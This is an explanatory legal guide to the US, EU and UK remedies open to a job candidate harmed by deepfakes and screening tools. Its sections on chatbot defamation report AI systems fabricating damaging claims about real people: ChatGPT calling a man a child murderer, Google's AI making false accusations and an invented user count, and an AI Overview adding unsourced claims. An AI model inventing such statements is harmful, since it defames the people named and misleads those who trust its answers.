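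Copyright law can help the nurse if the still picture in the clip is a selfie, because she normally owns the copyright and can send a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Platforms tend to act on these notices because they could otherwise lose their protection from copyright claims. If someone else took the picture, that person usually owns the copyright and would have to send the notice. A cloned voice alone gives her no copyright claim.

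The Take It Down Act of 2025 is much stronger, but it covers only intimate images. Werner, Sterba and Darcy, in the trade magazine HRO Today, explain that the act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to operate a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. A Tennessee meteorologist alleges that colleagues circulated sexual deepfakes of her. Someone in her position could use this system if the images appeared on a covered platform. A Washington state trooper alleges that colleagues shared a deepfake of him kissing another officer. The act is concerned with nudity and sexual conduct, so it probably doesn't cover that video or the nurse's clip.

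The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026 and then went to the House, would let victims sue the people who make and distribute deepfakes. It also covers only sexual material, so it wouldn't help the nurse.

Before reporting the account, the nurse should save the video with its sound, the web address, the follower count and the date the account opened, because these may disappear when the account does. She should also keep any message confirming that Instagram removed the account for impersonation, which may be the best evidence she can send to the screening company. She will need to report copies on other sites separately, and search engines may keep showing the old page for a while after it is gone.

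## What rights do candidates have under European and UK data-protection law?

A candidate in the EU or the UK can ask an employer to show her fabricated content it holds about her, correct or delete it, and stop using it while checking whether it is genuine. Unlike most of the American rights, these rights also apply when the recruiter found the content by searching Instagram.

Candidates' rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR protects personal data, which means any information relating to an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. It covers anyone who handles such data on a computer for more than personal or household reasons, so it applies whether or not the employer paid a third party. The hospital is a controller, and so is a screening company that, for example, keeps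 its own database of profiles.

Suppose the nurse applies to a hospital in Dublin, which buys a social-media report containing the impostor's clip.

| Right | Article | What the nurse gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 14 | What kind of data an organisation has collected about her elsewhere, and from where | One month, or when it first passes the data on, if sooner |
| Access | 15 | A copy of the data, with the source and the recipients | One month, or three for complex requests |
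| Rectification | 16 | Correction of inaccurate data, or an added statement | As for access |
| Erasure | 17 | Deletion, for example of data held unlawfully | As for access |
| Restriction | 18 | A freeze on using the data while the controller checks them | As for access |
| Notice to recipients | 19 | The controller tells everyone it gave the data to about the correction, deletion or freeze | None stated |

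### Finding out about the clip

The GDPR doesn't require an employer to send a candidate the report before rejecting her. The notice under Article 14 should reach her by the time a screening company acting as a controller sends the report to the hospital, but it may be only a line in a privacy policy about "publicly available social-media profiles", which wouldn't reveal the clip. An organisation can skip the notice if giving it would take disproportionate effort, though a screening company that used her email address to search for her accounts could hardly argue that.

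The access request is more useful. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that access must let people check that the data about them are correct, and that they need access to use their other rights. The nurse can send a request to both the hospital and the screening company the day she applies, without giving a reason. But the hospital could fill the job in three weeks and not answer her request until the fourth.

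The right of access also helps only if the employer has a record to send. If a recruiter watched the clip on a phone and wrote nothing down, the GDPR still applied to the search, but the hospital may have no record of it. The nurse would then know no more than an American candidate in the same position.

### Is the clip inaccurate if it exists?

The argument that a report is accurate because the video exists is weaker in Europe than in the US. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the Court of Justice held that accuracy depends on the purpose of collecting the data. The hospital collected the clip as evidence of how the nurse treats patients, and for that purpose it is inaccurate. UK law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", which also seems to cover a real link to a fake video.

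The nurse will still need evidence to have the record corrected. In *Deldits* (2025), which concerned a refugee's gender in a Hungarian register, the Court held that an authority may ask for the evidence it can reasonably expect the person to provide. That could be the same evidence the nurse would send in an American dispute. The GDPR also requires the controller to be able to show that it complies with the accuracy principle. If neither side can prove its case, the outcome may depend on the national court.

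A correction could be a note that an impostor made the account, but deletion is better because the next reader won't see the accusation. The nurse can ask for deletion on the ground that the hospital has no lawful reason to keep a fake about her. If she is thinking of suing, though, she may prefer another option the GDPR gives her, which is to have the hospital keep the clip without using it, because a deleted clip can't serve as evidence.

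When the screening company corrects or deletes the clip, Article 19 requires it to tell every employer that received the report, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The FCRA requires this only if she asks. As in the US, the employer doesn't have to reopen its decision.

### Why restriction may help most

Rectification and erasure depend on whether the clip is false, which can take months to establish. To have its use restricted, the nurse only has to contest its accuracy. The hospital can then store the clip but generally can't use it without her consent until there has been time to verify it, and must tell her before lifting the restriction.

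This is the closest European law comes to holding a candidate's place. If the restriction takes effect while the hospital is still choosing, the recruiter has to judge her application without the clip. She should also contest the account, the "disparaging" flag and any score based on them, because otherwise the hospital might set the clip aside and keep relying on the flag.

The hospital must act without undue delay, but the outer limit is a month, which is too long for a freeze to be much use. It could also rely on an exception for protecting another person's rights and argue that patients would be at risk. That argument is stronger for a hospital than for most employers, but the hospital would have to explain why it needs an unverified clip when it could call her current ward manager. A freeze also can't make a recruiter forget a video they have already watched. If the hospital chooses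 someone else and gives an ordinary reason, she will struggle to prove that the clip played a part.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. A vendor might argue that it only supplies a score and the employer decides.

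*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

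The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if it played a "determining role" in whether the applicant got credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

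The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning fits a match score in recruiting software well. Whether it applies probably depends on what recruiters do with the score.

| How the hospital uses the tool | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Nobody opens applications that score below 4 out of 5 | Probably |
| Recruiters open every application but almost always follow the score | Probably |
| Recruiters read every application and often disagree with the score | Probably not |
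| The vendor's analyst reviews the flagged clip and a recruiter watches it | Probably not |

The last row describes the nurse's situation if the report comes from a company like Fama, whose analysts check every flagged item. Article 22 protects people against decisions that no human has properly considered, so it doesn't help much if a human reviewer has watched the fake and believed it.

When Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. European regulators accepted in their 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated shortlisting. Consent is harder to rely on, because an applicant who fears losing the job isn't really free to refuse. Where the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the nurse can ask for someone at the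 hospital to intervene, explain that the account isn't hers and contest the decision.

### What explanation the candidate can demand

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which didn't explain the refusal.

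An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the scores it had produced for others with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice held that the law gives people a real right to an explanation, but that a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't qualify, because most people couldn't understand it. The company must instead describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to see which of her data it used and how.

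The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. That would help someone harmed by a fake. If the vendor told the nurse that she scored 2.5 but would have scored 4 without an Instagram video, she would know what to dispute, which she would not if it said only that "online conduct" had lowered her score. She could still use the ordinary right of access to ask for the video, and the Court confirmed that this right also covers the profile a company generates.

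A company that considers some of this a trade secret can't simply refuse to disclose it. It has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

The customer won her first ruling in Austria in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. A candidate can't wait that long for a job, so the judgment may mainly help by prompting vendors to prepare explanations in advance.

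### Removing a false page from search results

The nurse can also ask a search engine to stop showing a page when someone searches for her name. In *TU and RE v Google*, two managers of an investment group asked Google to remove links to articles that they said contained false claims about the group. Google refused because it didn't know whether the articles were accurate.

According to *Right to erasure* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, a person who wants a search engine to remove a link must show that the information, or a part of it that isn't minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and in principle don't need to have won a case against the website first. If the evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine must remove the link. It doesn't have to look for evidence itself,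 and if the inaccuracy isn't obvious, it can refuse until a regulator or court orders otherwise. If it knows of regulatory or court proceedings over the content, it must warn users that the content is contested.

Someone with a forensic report, or a screenshot of Instagram's decision to remove the account, would have a good case. An invented article accusing the nurse of mocking a patient would be harder to challenge, because she would have to show that something never happened. A statement from the hospital that it had no such patient or complaint might be enough.

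The Court treated thumbnails separately because a search engine shows them without the page that explains them. Google has to weigh what people learn from the picture itself, along with any text displayed beside it. Google could therefore have to remove a deepfake still from its image results even if a news article debunking it stays up.

Delisting affects only searches for the person's name, and the page stays online. The Court held in 2019 that EU law doesn't require Google to delist worldwide, so a recruiter in New York may still find the page. Delisting also doesn't affect a screening tool that searches Instagram directly. The 2022 judgment concerned links and thumbnails, not AI-written summaries. There is a good argument for treating summaries more strictly, because the search company's own software writes the false sentence, but that question seems to be open.

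### When a chatbot invented the claim

ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, as a murderer. When he typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it described two boys, aged 7 and 10, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. It also said that he had tried to kill a third son. Some details, such as the age gap between his children, were roughly right.

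The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data-protection authority on March 20, 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing false results about people. noyb's case page still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026. The page's last entry, from June 30, 2025, records an update from the Irish regulator, which now leads the case.

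The answer was false, but it isn't certain how ChatGPT came to write it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen leave some questions* notes that noyb published only a screenshot of the conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The site couldn't get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to repeat the claim. OpenAI attributes the answer to an older version of ChatGPT.

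It is harder to say what a correction would involve. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that, in response to an earlier complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Dawn (2025) reports that ChatGPT now searches the web and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but that noyb maintains the false information is still in the system. That may not be literally true, because the model may have put the claim together from common patterns in crime stories without ever storing it. Hamburg's data-protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data at all, although its answers can contain it. On that view, a person could challenge the answer but couldn't demand a change to the model.

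A candidate can act against an employer without waiting for the Irish regulator. If a recruiter pastes a chatbot's answer into the nurse's file, the hospital holds that text and must respond if she asks to have it corrected or deleted. The chatbot may still give the next recruiter the same answer, and blocking her name in the chatbot would also hide true information about her.

### What is different in the UK

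If the nurse applied in Leeds instead, her rights to access, correction, deletion and restriction would be much the same. UK courts can consider Court of Justice rulings made since the end of 2020, including SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but don't have to follow them.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. An employer can now generally make a solely automated decision about a candidate on an ordinary legal ground, such as its legitimate interests. It must tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The stricter rules still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.

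A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and whoever judges this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A recruiter who clicks "reject" on every low score probably isn't meaningfully involved. But if the score comes from an outside vendor, a UK court could treat it as preparation for the employer's decision, a reading the Court of Justice rejected in SCHUFA.

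The Act also limits an access request to what a "reasonable and proportionate search" would find. Since June 2026, organisations must have a way to receive data-protection complaints and acknowledge them within 30 days, which is slow for someone in the middle of an application. A separate exemption covers confidential job references, so if a former colleague repeated the fake accusation in one, the nurse couldn't use an access request to see it.

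The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published the results of its audits of AI recruitment tools in November 2024 and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with protected characteristics, and some guessed gender or ethnicity from names. Others collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely in databases of potential candidates, without those people's knowledge. The audits didn't focus on fabricated content, but a candidate can't dispute a false entry in a database she doesn't know exists. Some vendors also wrongly described themselves as processors, which only follow a customer's instructions, when they were controllers. Such a vendor may send a candidate's data request back to the employer instead of answering it.

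### The AI Act's duties for hiring tools

The EU's AI Act classes software for recruiting people, filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. That should cover most screening tools sold to employers. Vendors will have to manage risks, test for accuracy and design the tool so people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates that they are using it. Employers must also make sure any input data they control are relevant to the tool's purpose, but that isn't the same as checking whether a video is real.

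Unlike the Act's labelling duties, these duties don't apply yet. An amendment moved their start date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the new date applies to employment tools. Systems already on the market are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an employer could still be using an exempt tool in 2028.

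Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it could help the nurse even if a recruiter watched the clip and made the choice. That would fill much of the gap left by Article 22. It's unclear whether the delay covers Article 86, because the article isn't one of the duties on vendors and employers. But the right depends on the system counting as high-risk, so a candidate probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

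A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because a recruiter asks it about the nurse. But if the hospital set one up to evaluate candidates, it could take on the vendor's duties as well as its own.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A separate part of the package, which is already law, delayed the AI Act's duties. The GDPR changes are still under negotiation, and two of them could affect candidates.

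The Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a ban with exceptions to a permission with conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that an employer could then call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A hospital with 40 applicants could hardly argue today that it needs software to reject some of them, but under the proposal it might be able to. The first compromise text in the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

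The other proposal would let people request access only for data-protection purposes, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. The nurse would probably still qualify if she wanted to check whether her file was accurate, but an employer might refuse by claiming that she wanted evidence for a lawsuit. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, according to Turki (2026), who reports on a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The study concludes that the package would weaken workers' data rights. AK Europa and the institute both speak for workers, so they have a reason to stress the risks, but an employer would have an obvious incentive to question a rejected candidate's motives.

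The Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member governments had agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament has to settle its own position before the two sides can negotiate, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and online-privacy parts, according to noyb's *Ranking*. Anyone applying for a job in the next few months will almost certainly do so under the current Article 22.

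## Who is liable when a screening tool acts on a fake?

Whoever made the fake is usually liable, but the candidate may never learn who that was, and the maker may have no money. In the United States, the screening company is often the best defendant because the FCRA lets candidates sue it and recover their legal costs if they win. Under US law, the platform that hosted the fake is mostly immune, and an employer that followed the notice rules rarely owes a rejected candidate anything. European law makes it easier to claim from the employer.

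Suppose the nurse's former colleague made the clip and posted it on Instagram. A blogger wrote about it, a chatbot repeated the blogger's accusation to a recruiter, and a screening company put the clip in its report. The hospital then rejected her.

### The colleague who made it

The nurse could sue her former colleague for defamation. In the United States she would have to show that the colleague made a false statement of fact about her to other people, was at least negligent about whether it was true, and harmed her. The colleague cloned her voice, so they knew she had never said the words. Many states presume harm when a false statement suggests that someone is unfit for their profession. The colleague could call the clip a parody, but viewers have no reason to take it as a joke when the account has the nurse's name and photo on it.

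Proving who did it is harder. The nurse can sue an unnamed person and ask a court to order Instagram to disclose the email address and connection records behind the account. American courts protect anonymous speech, so they usually ask for evidence first. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court held that a town councillor could not unmask an online critic until he produced enough evidence to survive a motion for judgment without a trial. The nurse could probably meet that test by swearing she never said the words and showing that the account isn't hers. But she would need a lawyer, and many states allow only a year to sue for defamation.

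Even if she identifies the colleague, that person may be unable to pay, and home insurance policies commonly exclude deliberate harm. Kathryn Albert is suing both Dazhon Darien and the school system, which is much more likely to have the money.

### The platform that hosted it

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service, or a user of one, as the publisher of information that someone else provided, even when the service knows about the content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake adverts for offensive T-shirts with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran complained repeatedly, but the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, held that AOL was not liable for removing them too slowly.

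Section 230 would almost certainly defeat the nurse's defamation claim against Instagram. It also protects people who merely shared the clip, but it doesn't cover false statements they added.

In the EU, a platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. The Court of Justice went further in *Russmedia* (December 2025). In 2018 an anonymous user of a Romanian classified-ads site posted an advert that falsely claimed a woman was offering sexual services and included her photos and phone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and a second court overturned the award.

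The Court of Justice held that the company was a controller of the personal data in the advert, because it published adverts for its own commercial purposes. Before publication, it therefore had to check whether an advert contained sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and whether the advertiser was the person described or had their explicit consent. The protection for hosts did not exempt the company from these duties.

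It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond marketplaces. Instagram also makes money from what its users post, so the nurse could argue that the same reasoning covers it. But even if that argument succeeded, Instagram would not have had to check her clip before publication, because the clip doesn't reveal anything about her health, religion or sex life. The ruling would help the target of a sexual deepfake more.

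### The AI company whose chatbot repeated it

Section 230 may not protect a chatbot's answer, because the company's own software writes the words. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses why the section does not cover AI-generated content. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a lawsuit over its chatbot's false statements.

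An answer that closely follows someone else's article is a harder case. The AI company could say the accusation came from the blogger. The nurse would have a better claim if the chatbot had gone further than the blogger, for example by changing "appears to mock a patient" to "mocked a patient".

Three North American lawsuits over AI-generated statements have produced no final ruling in the plaintiff's favour. The radio host Mark Walters lost his case against OpenAI in Georgia in May 2025. Ashley MacIsaac dropped his Ontario claim against Google in July 2026. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is continuing after Judge Adams refused to dismiss it (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

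#### Publication

Defamation requires that someone other than the victim received the statement. Google said Starbuck had not identified who saw 22 false statements, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal conviction. Starbuck replied that two people had asked him about claims they got from Google's AI, and that the AI's own output put the number of users given false statements about him at 2,843,917.

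The judge accepted this for now, because at this stage Delaware courts ask only whether the allegations could possibly be true. The 2.8 million figure is weak evidence, since a chatbot is unlikely to have access to such records and could easily have invented the number. For the nurse, one recruiter would be enough, but she needs the recruiter's chat history and may not know that it exists.

In Canada, Google could have argued that an AI summary is like a list of links. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011) that merely linking to a defamatory page does not publish it. Winkler, a legal commentator quoted in National Post, finds it hard to imagine that this ruling would protect an AI Overview, because Google publishes its own summary. Quebec's Court of Appeal has already refused to let Google use *Crookes* to defend its search links (Lenczner Slaght, 2026), but it relied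 partly on a Quebec statute.

MacIsaac also argued that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" of the summary, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. This matters because the summary harmed him when community members passed it on to the council. A recruiter who tells a hiring manager what a chatbot said about a candidate has done much the same thing.

#### Fault

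Walters's case began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly told him that Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make things up. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the judge rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful the company was. Walters also had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently.

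Walters also counted as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading, and Walters did not challenge that evidence. Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI helps set the industry's standards, so it may always be able to meet them.

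Starbuck has a stronger argument about fault, because he says he warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received his letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The judge had not seen the letters, but she thought it possible that they identified the same false claims and that Google did nothing. She also refused to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google built its AI to defame him, which rests on what the chatbot told him about itself. That theory will probably be much harder to prove than the warnings.

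The nurse is a private person, so she would generally have to prove only negligence. If she sends the AI company proof that the clip is fake and the chatbot repeats the accusation a week later, she has much better evidence of carelessness than Walters had.

Canadian law makes this easier still, because a plaintiff there does not have to prove that the defendant was careless or meant harm, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' *When AI Speaks for Itself*. MacIsaac alleged fault anyway, perhaps to support his claim for punitive damages. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* quotes his argument that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that its overviews could be wrong. He also called the product's design defective and said that Google should not be less liable for its software than for a human spokesperson who made the same claims.

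#### Disclaimers

AI companies argue that their warnings about mistakes stop a reasonable person from taking an answer as fact. This argument succeeded in Walters's case, where the journalist had seen the warnings, already knew that ChatGPT made things up, and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. But Goldman notes that if disclaimers alone were enough, nobody could win this kind of case.

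In Starbuck's case, Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers at that stage because the record didn't show what they said or who saw them. She added that Delaware law doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement. That would help the nurse, because a cautious recruiter may reject her without being sure the accusation is true.

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich rejected the disclaimer argument and ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. An AI Overview had described one publisher as known for dubious business practices and linked both to companies they had nothing to do with. The first source it cited did not mention either publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

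The court reasoned that readers may take a complete answer at face value, and that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It treated the text as Google's own statement because Google's software had reworded the results and added claims found in none of the sources. It also worried that victims of an invented claim would have nobody else to sue.

This reasoning fits MacIsaac's situation better than the nurse's, because the chatbot that repeated the blogger's accusation didn't invent it, and the nurse could sue the blogger. But the chatbot did put the accusation into its own words, which the Munich court also considered important. The order is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to Security Management.

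In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on the view that companies can be liable for what their AI systems generate. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot made up, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable for an AI Overview. An appeals court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may now review that case.

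### The screening company

The nurse's strongest claim under American law is probably that the screening company broke the FCRA's rule on reasonable procedures. She would have to prove that the report was inaccurate, that the company's procedures were not reasonable, and that she lost the job as a result. The last point is easier to prove if the hospital had already offered her the job subject to a background check.

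How much she can recover depends on whether the company broke the law negligently or wilfully. Under the U.S. Code, she can recover only her actual losses, such as wages, plus legal costs if the company was negligent. If the violation was wilful, she can choose between her actual losses and a fixed sum of $100 to $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages. The fixed sum matters mostly in class actions, because an individual's actual losses can be much larger. A nurse who spent ten weeks out of work at $1,500 a week would have lost $15,000.

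The company would mainly argue that its procedures were reasonable because it matched three details before accepting an account. It could add that its competitors don't check for fakes either. The nurse could answer that a whole industry can be careless, and that it would have taken almost no effort to notice that the account was opened the week after she applied. A court would have to decide without an established standard.

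Wilful violations include reckless ones, but in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) the Supreme Court held that a company isn't reckless if its reading of the Act was reasonable. No appeals court or regulator seems to have told screening companies to test for fabricated content, so the nurse would struggle to show that the first report was reckless. Her case gets stronger if she disputes the clip and sends proof that Instagram removed the account for impersonation, but the company keeps the clip anyway.

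#### Can a screening company use Section 230?

The company could argue that the impostor, not the company, provided the clip. *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022) makes that argument difficult. The defendant sold background reports compiled from public records, and the plaintiffs said it had replaced details of criminal charges with its own misleading summaries.

The appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 did not block claims about duties such as giving people a copy of their file, because those claims don't treat the company as a publisher. It also let the inaccuracy claims continue, because the company had allegedly created the inaccuracies itself.

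This helps the nurse considerably. The colleague made the recording, but the screening company decided the account was hers and told the hospital so. If the report had only linked to the clip without saying whose it was, the company could more plausibly have argued that everything false in it came from someone else. The ruling binds federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

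#### Who can sue in federal court

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business had suffered a concrete harm. The others couldn't sue for damages in federal court, although their files contained the same error.

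The nurse passes this test because the hospital received her report. Someone whose file contains a fake probably doesn't pass if no employer has bought the file yet. Giving up on applying for jobs doesn't help either. Orrick's *Judge dismisses FCRA credit reporting dispute, rejects 'futility exception'* (2026) describes a New York woman who said someone had opened a student loan in her name. She had never applied for credit because she thought it would be futile, and the judge dismissed her case because no third party had seen the reports.

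State courts can also hear FCRA claims, and they have their own rules about who can sue. California's appeals courts now disagree about whether a plaintiff must have a concrete injury. One required it in *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), but another refused to follow that decision on June 4, 2026, according to Fliegel and Simons's *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*.

The California Court of Appeal's new case, *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc*, concerned a trucking company's background-check forms. The judges noted that Congress wrote "actual damages sustained by the consumer" for one remedy but only "damages" for the fixed sum, and concluded that a person can claim the fixed sum without proving any loss. Until the state's Supreme Court settles the question, the result may depend on where in California the candidate sues.

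California's own law on investigative reports can be worth more, because candidates can claim a fixed $10,000 without proving harm. The law firm Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026) describes a ruling in favour of tenants who had got their apartments and found nothing inaccurate in their reports. A nurse who lost a job over a fake would be in a stronger position than those tenants.

#### Why she may not be able to sue it for defamation

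The FCRA protects screening companies from some lawsuits in return for letting candidates see their reports. A person generally can't sue the screening company, its source or the employer for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information that the Act's disclosures revealed. If the nurse learned about the clip from the copy the hospital sent her, this limit probably applies. It might not apply if she found out some other way.

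An exception applies to false information that someone supplied with malice or to injure the person. In *Thornton v. Equifax, Inc.* (1980), the Eighth Circuit described this arrangement as a qualified immunity for agencies. The exception would cover the colleague, but a screening company that believed the clip was real has not acted with malice.

A plaintiff who wins over a jury may still lose the award on appeal. In *Cousin v. Trans Union Corporation* (2001), an appeals court threw out $50,000 in compensation and $4.47 million in punitive damages. Judge DeMoss wrote the opinion, which held that no reasonable jury could have found wilfulness or malice and that the evidence of actual losses was too weak.

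Under the U.S. Code, she also has to sue within two years after she discovers the violation or five years after it happens, whichever comes first. A candidate who keeps losing jobs and finds the clip six years after the report can no longer sue over that report.

### The employer

American employers can generally reject an applicant for a bad or mistaken reason unless a specific law forbids it. The FCRA requires the hospital to send the nurse the report but doesn't require it to check that the report is true. If the hospital followed the required steps and believed the clip, it has probably broken no federal law.

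If the hospital rejected the nurse without first sending her the report, she may have a claim. In *Long v. SEPTA* (2018), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let applicants sue a transit agency that had rejected them without first sending them their reports, even though the reports were accurate. The nurse would have a stronger argument, because she could have told the hospital about the impostor. She has little recourse if the hospital failed to send the notice required after a rejection, since most courts hold that only regulators can enforce that requirement.

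An existing employee may have more options, such as relying on a contract, a union agreement or a dismissal procedure the employer must follow. Eric Eiswert, for example, sued his school district and reached a settlement.

#### When a fake supports a discrimination claim

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent if they had let its software reject applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and got none of them. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, according to Karasik, Maatman and Schaller in *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*.

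On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment law continue too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers are. Applicants outside California can use the law if the screening happened in the state. The case is at an early stage, and nobody has proved that the software discriminates.

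The clip alone wouldn't give the nurse a discrimination claim, because mocking a patient has nothing to do with her own race, sex, age or disability. Even if the clip is fake, she would need to show that the hospital treated her worse because of one of those traits, or that its methods screened out a protected group.

Other fakes fit better:

- A forged post suggests that the candidate has a serious illness, and the employer rejects her because of it. US disability law protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled.
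- An employer rejects anyone with sexual images online. Sexual deepfakes mostly show women, so the policy could exclude far more women than men.
- An employer phones male candidates to ask about a suspicious clip but rejects female candidates without asking.

A claim based on the second example would need statistics showing the effect on women, which a single candidate is unlikely to have. The agent theory also fits software that rejects people automatically better than it fits a company that sends a report and leaves the decision to the hospital.

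### Compensation under European law

Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone claim compensation from a controller that harmed them by breaking the regulation. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the person must show an infringement, some damage and a link between the two, but that the damage needn't be serious. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (2023), it held that the controller must prove it was not at fault.

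In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee accidentally sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to someone who had worked with him. The Court held that feelings such as annoyance or worry about one's reputation can count as damage if the person proves them. The nurse could therefore claim for distress as well as lost wages. National courts decide the amount, and awards for distress are often small.

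The GDPR requires only "every reasonable step" to keep data accurate, so holding a false clip isn't automatically an infringement. The nurse's claim is much stronger if she told the hospital that the account was an impostor's and the hospital kept using the clip without checking. She would also have to show that she would otherwise have got the job, which is difficult if the hospital had 40 applicants.

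One big advantage of Article 82 over American law is that she can claim the full amount from either the hospital or the screening company if both were controllers and both were responsible for the same damage. The two then have to settle their shares between themselves. The UK has much the same rules.

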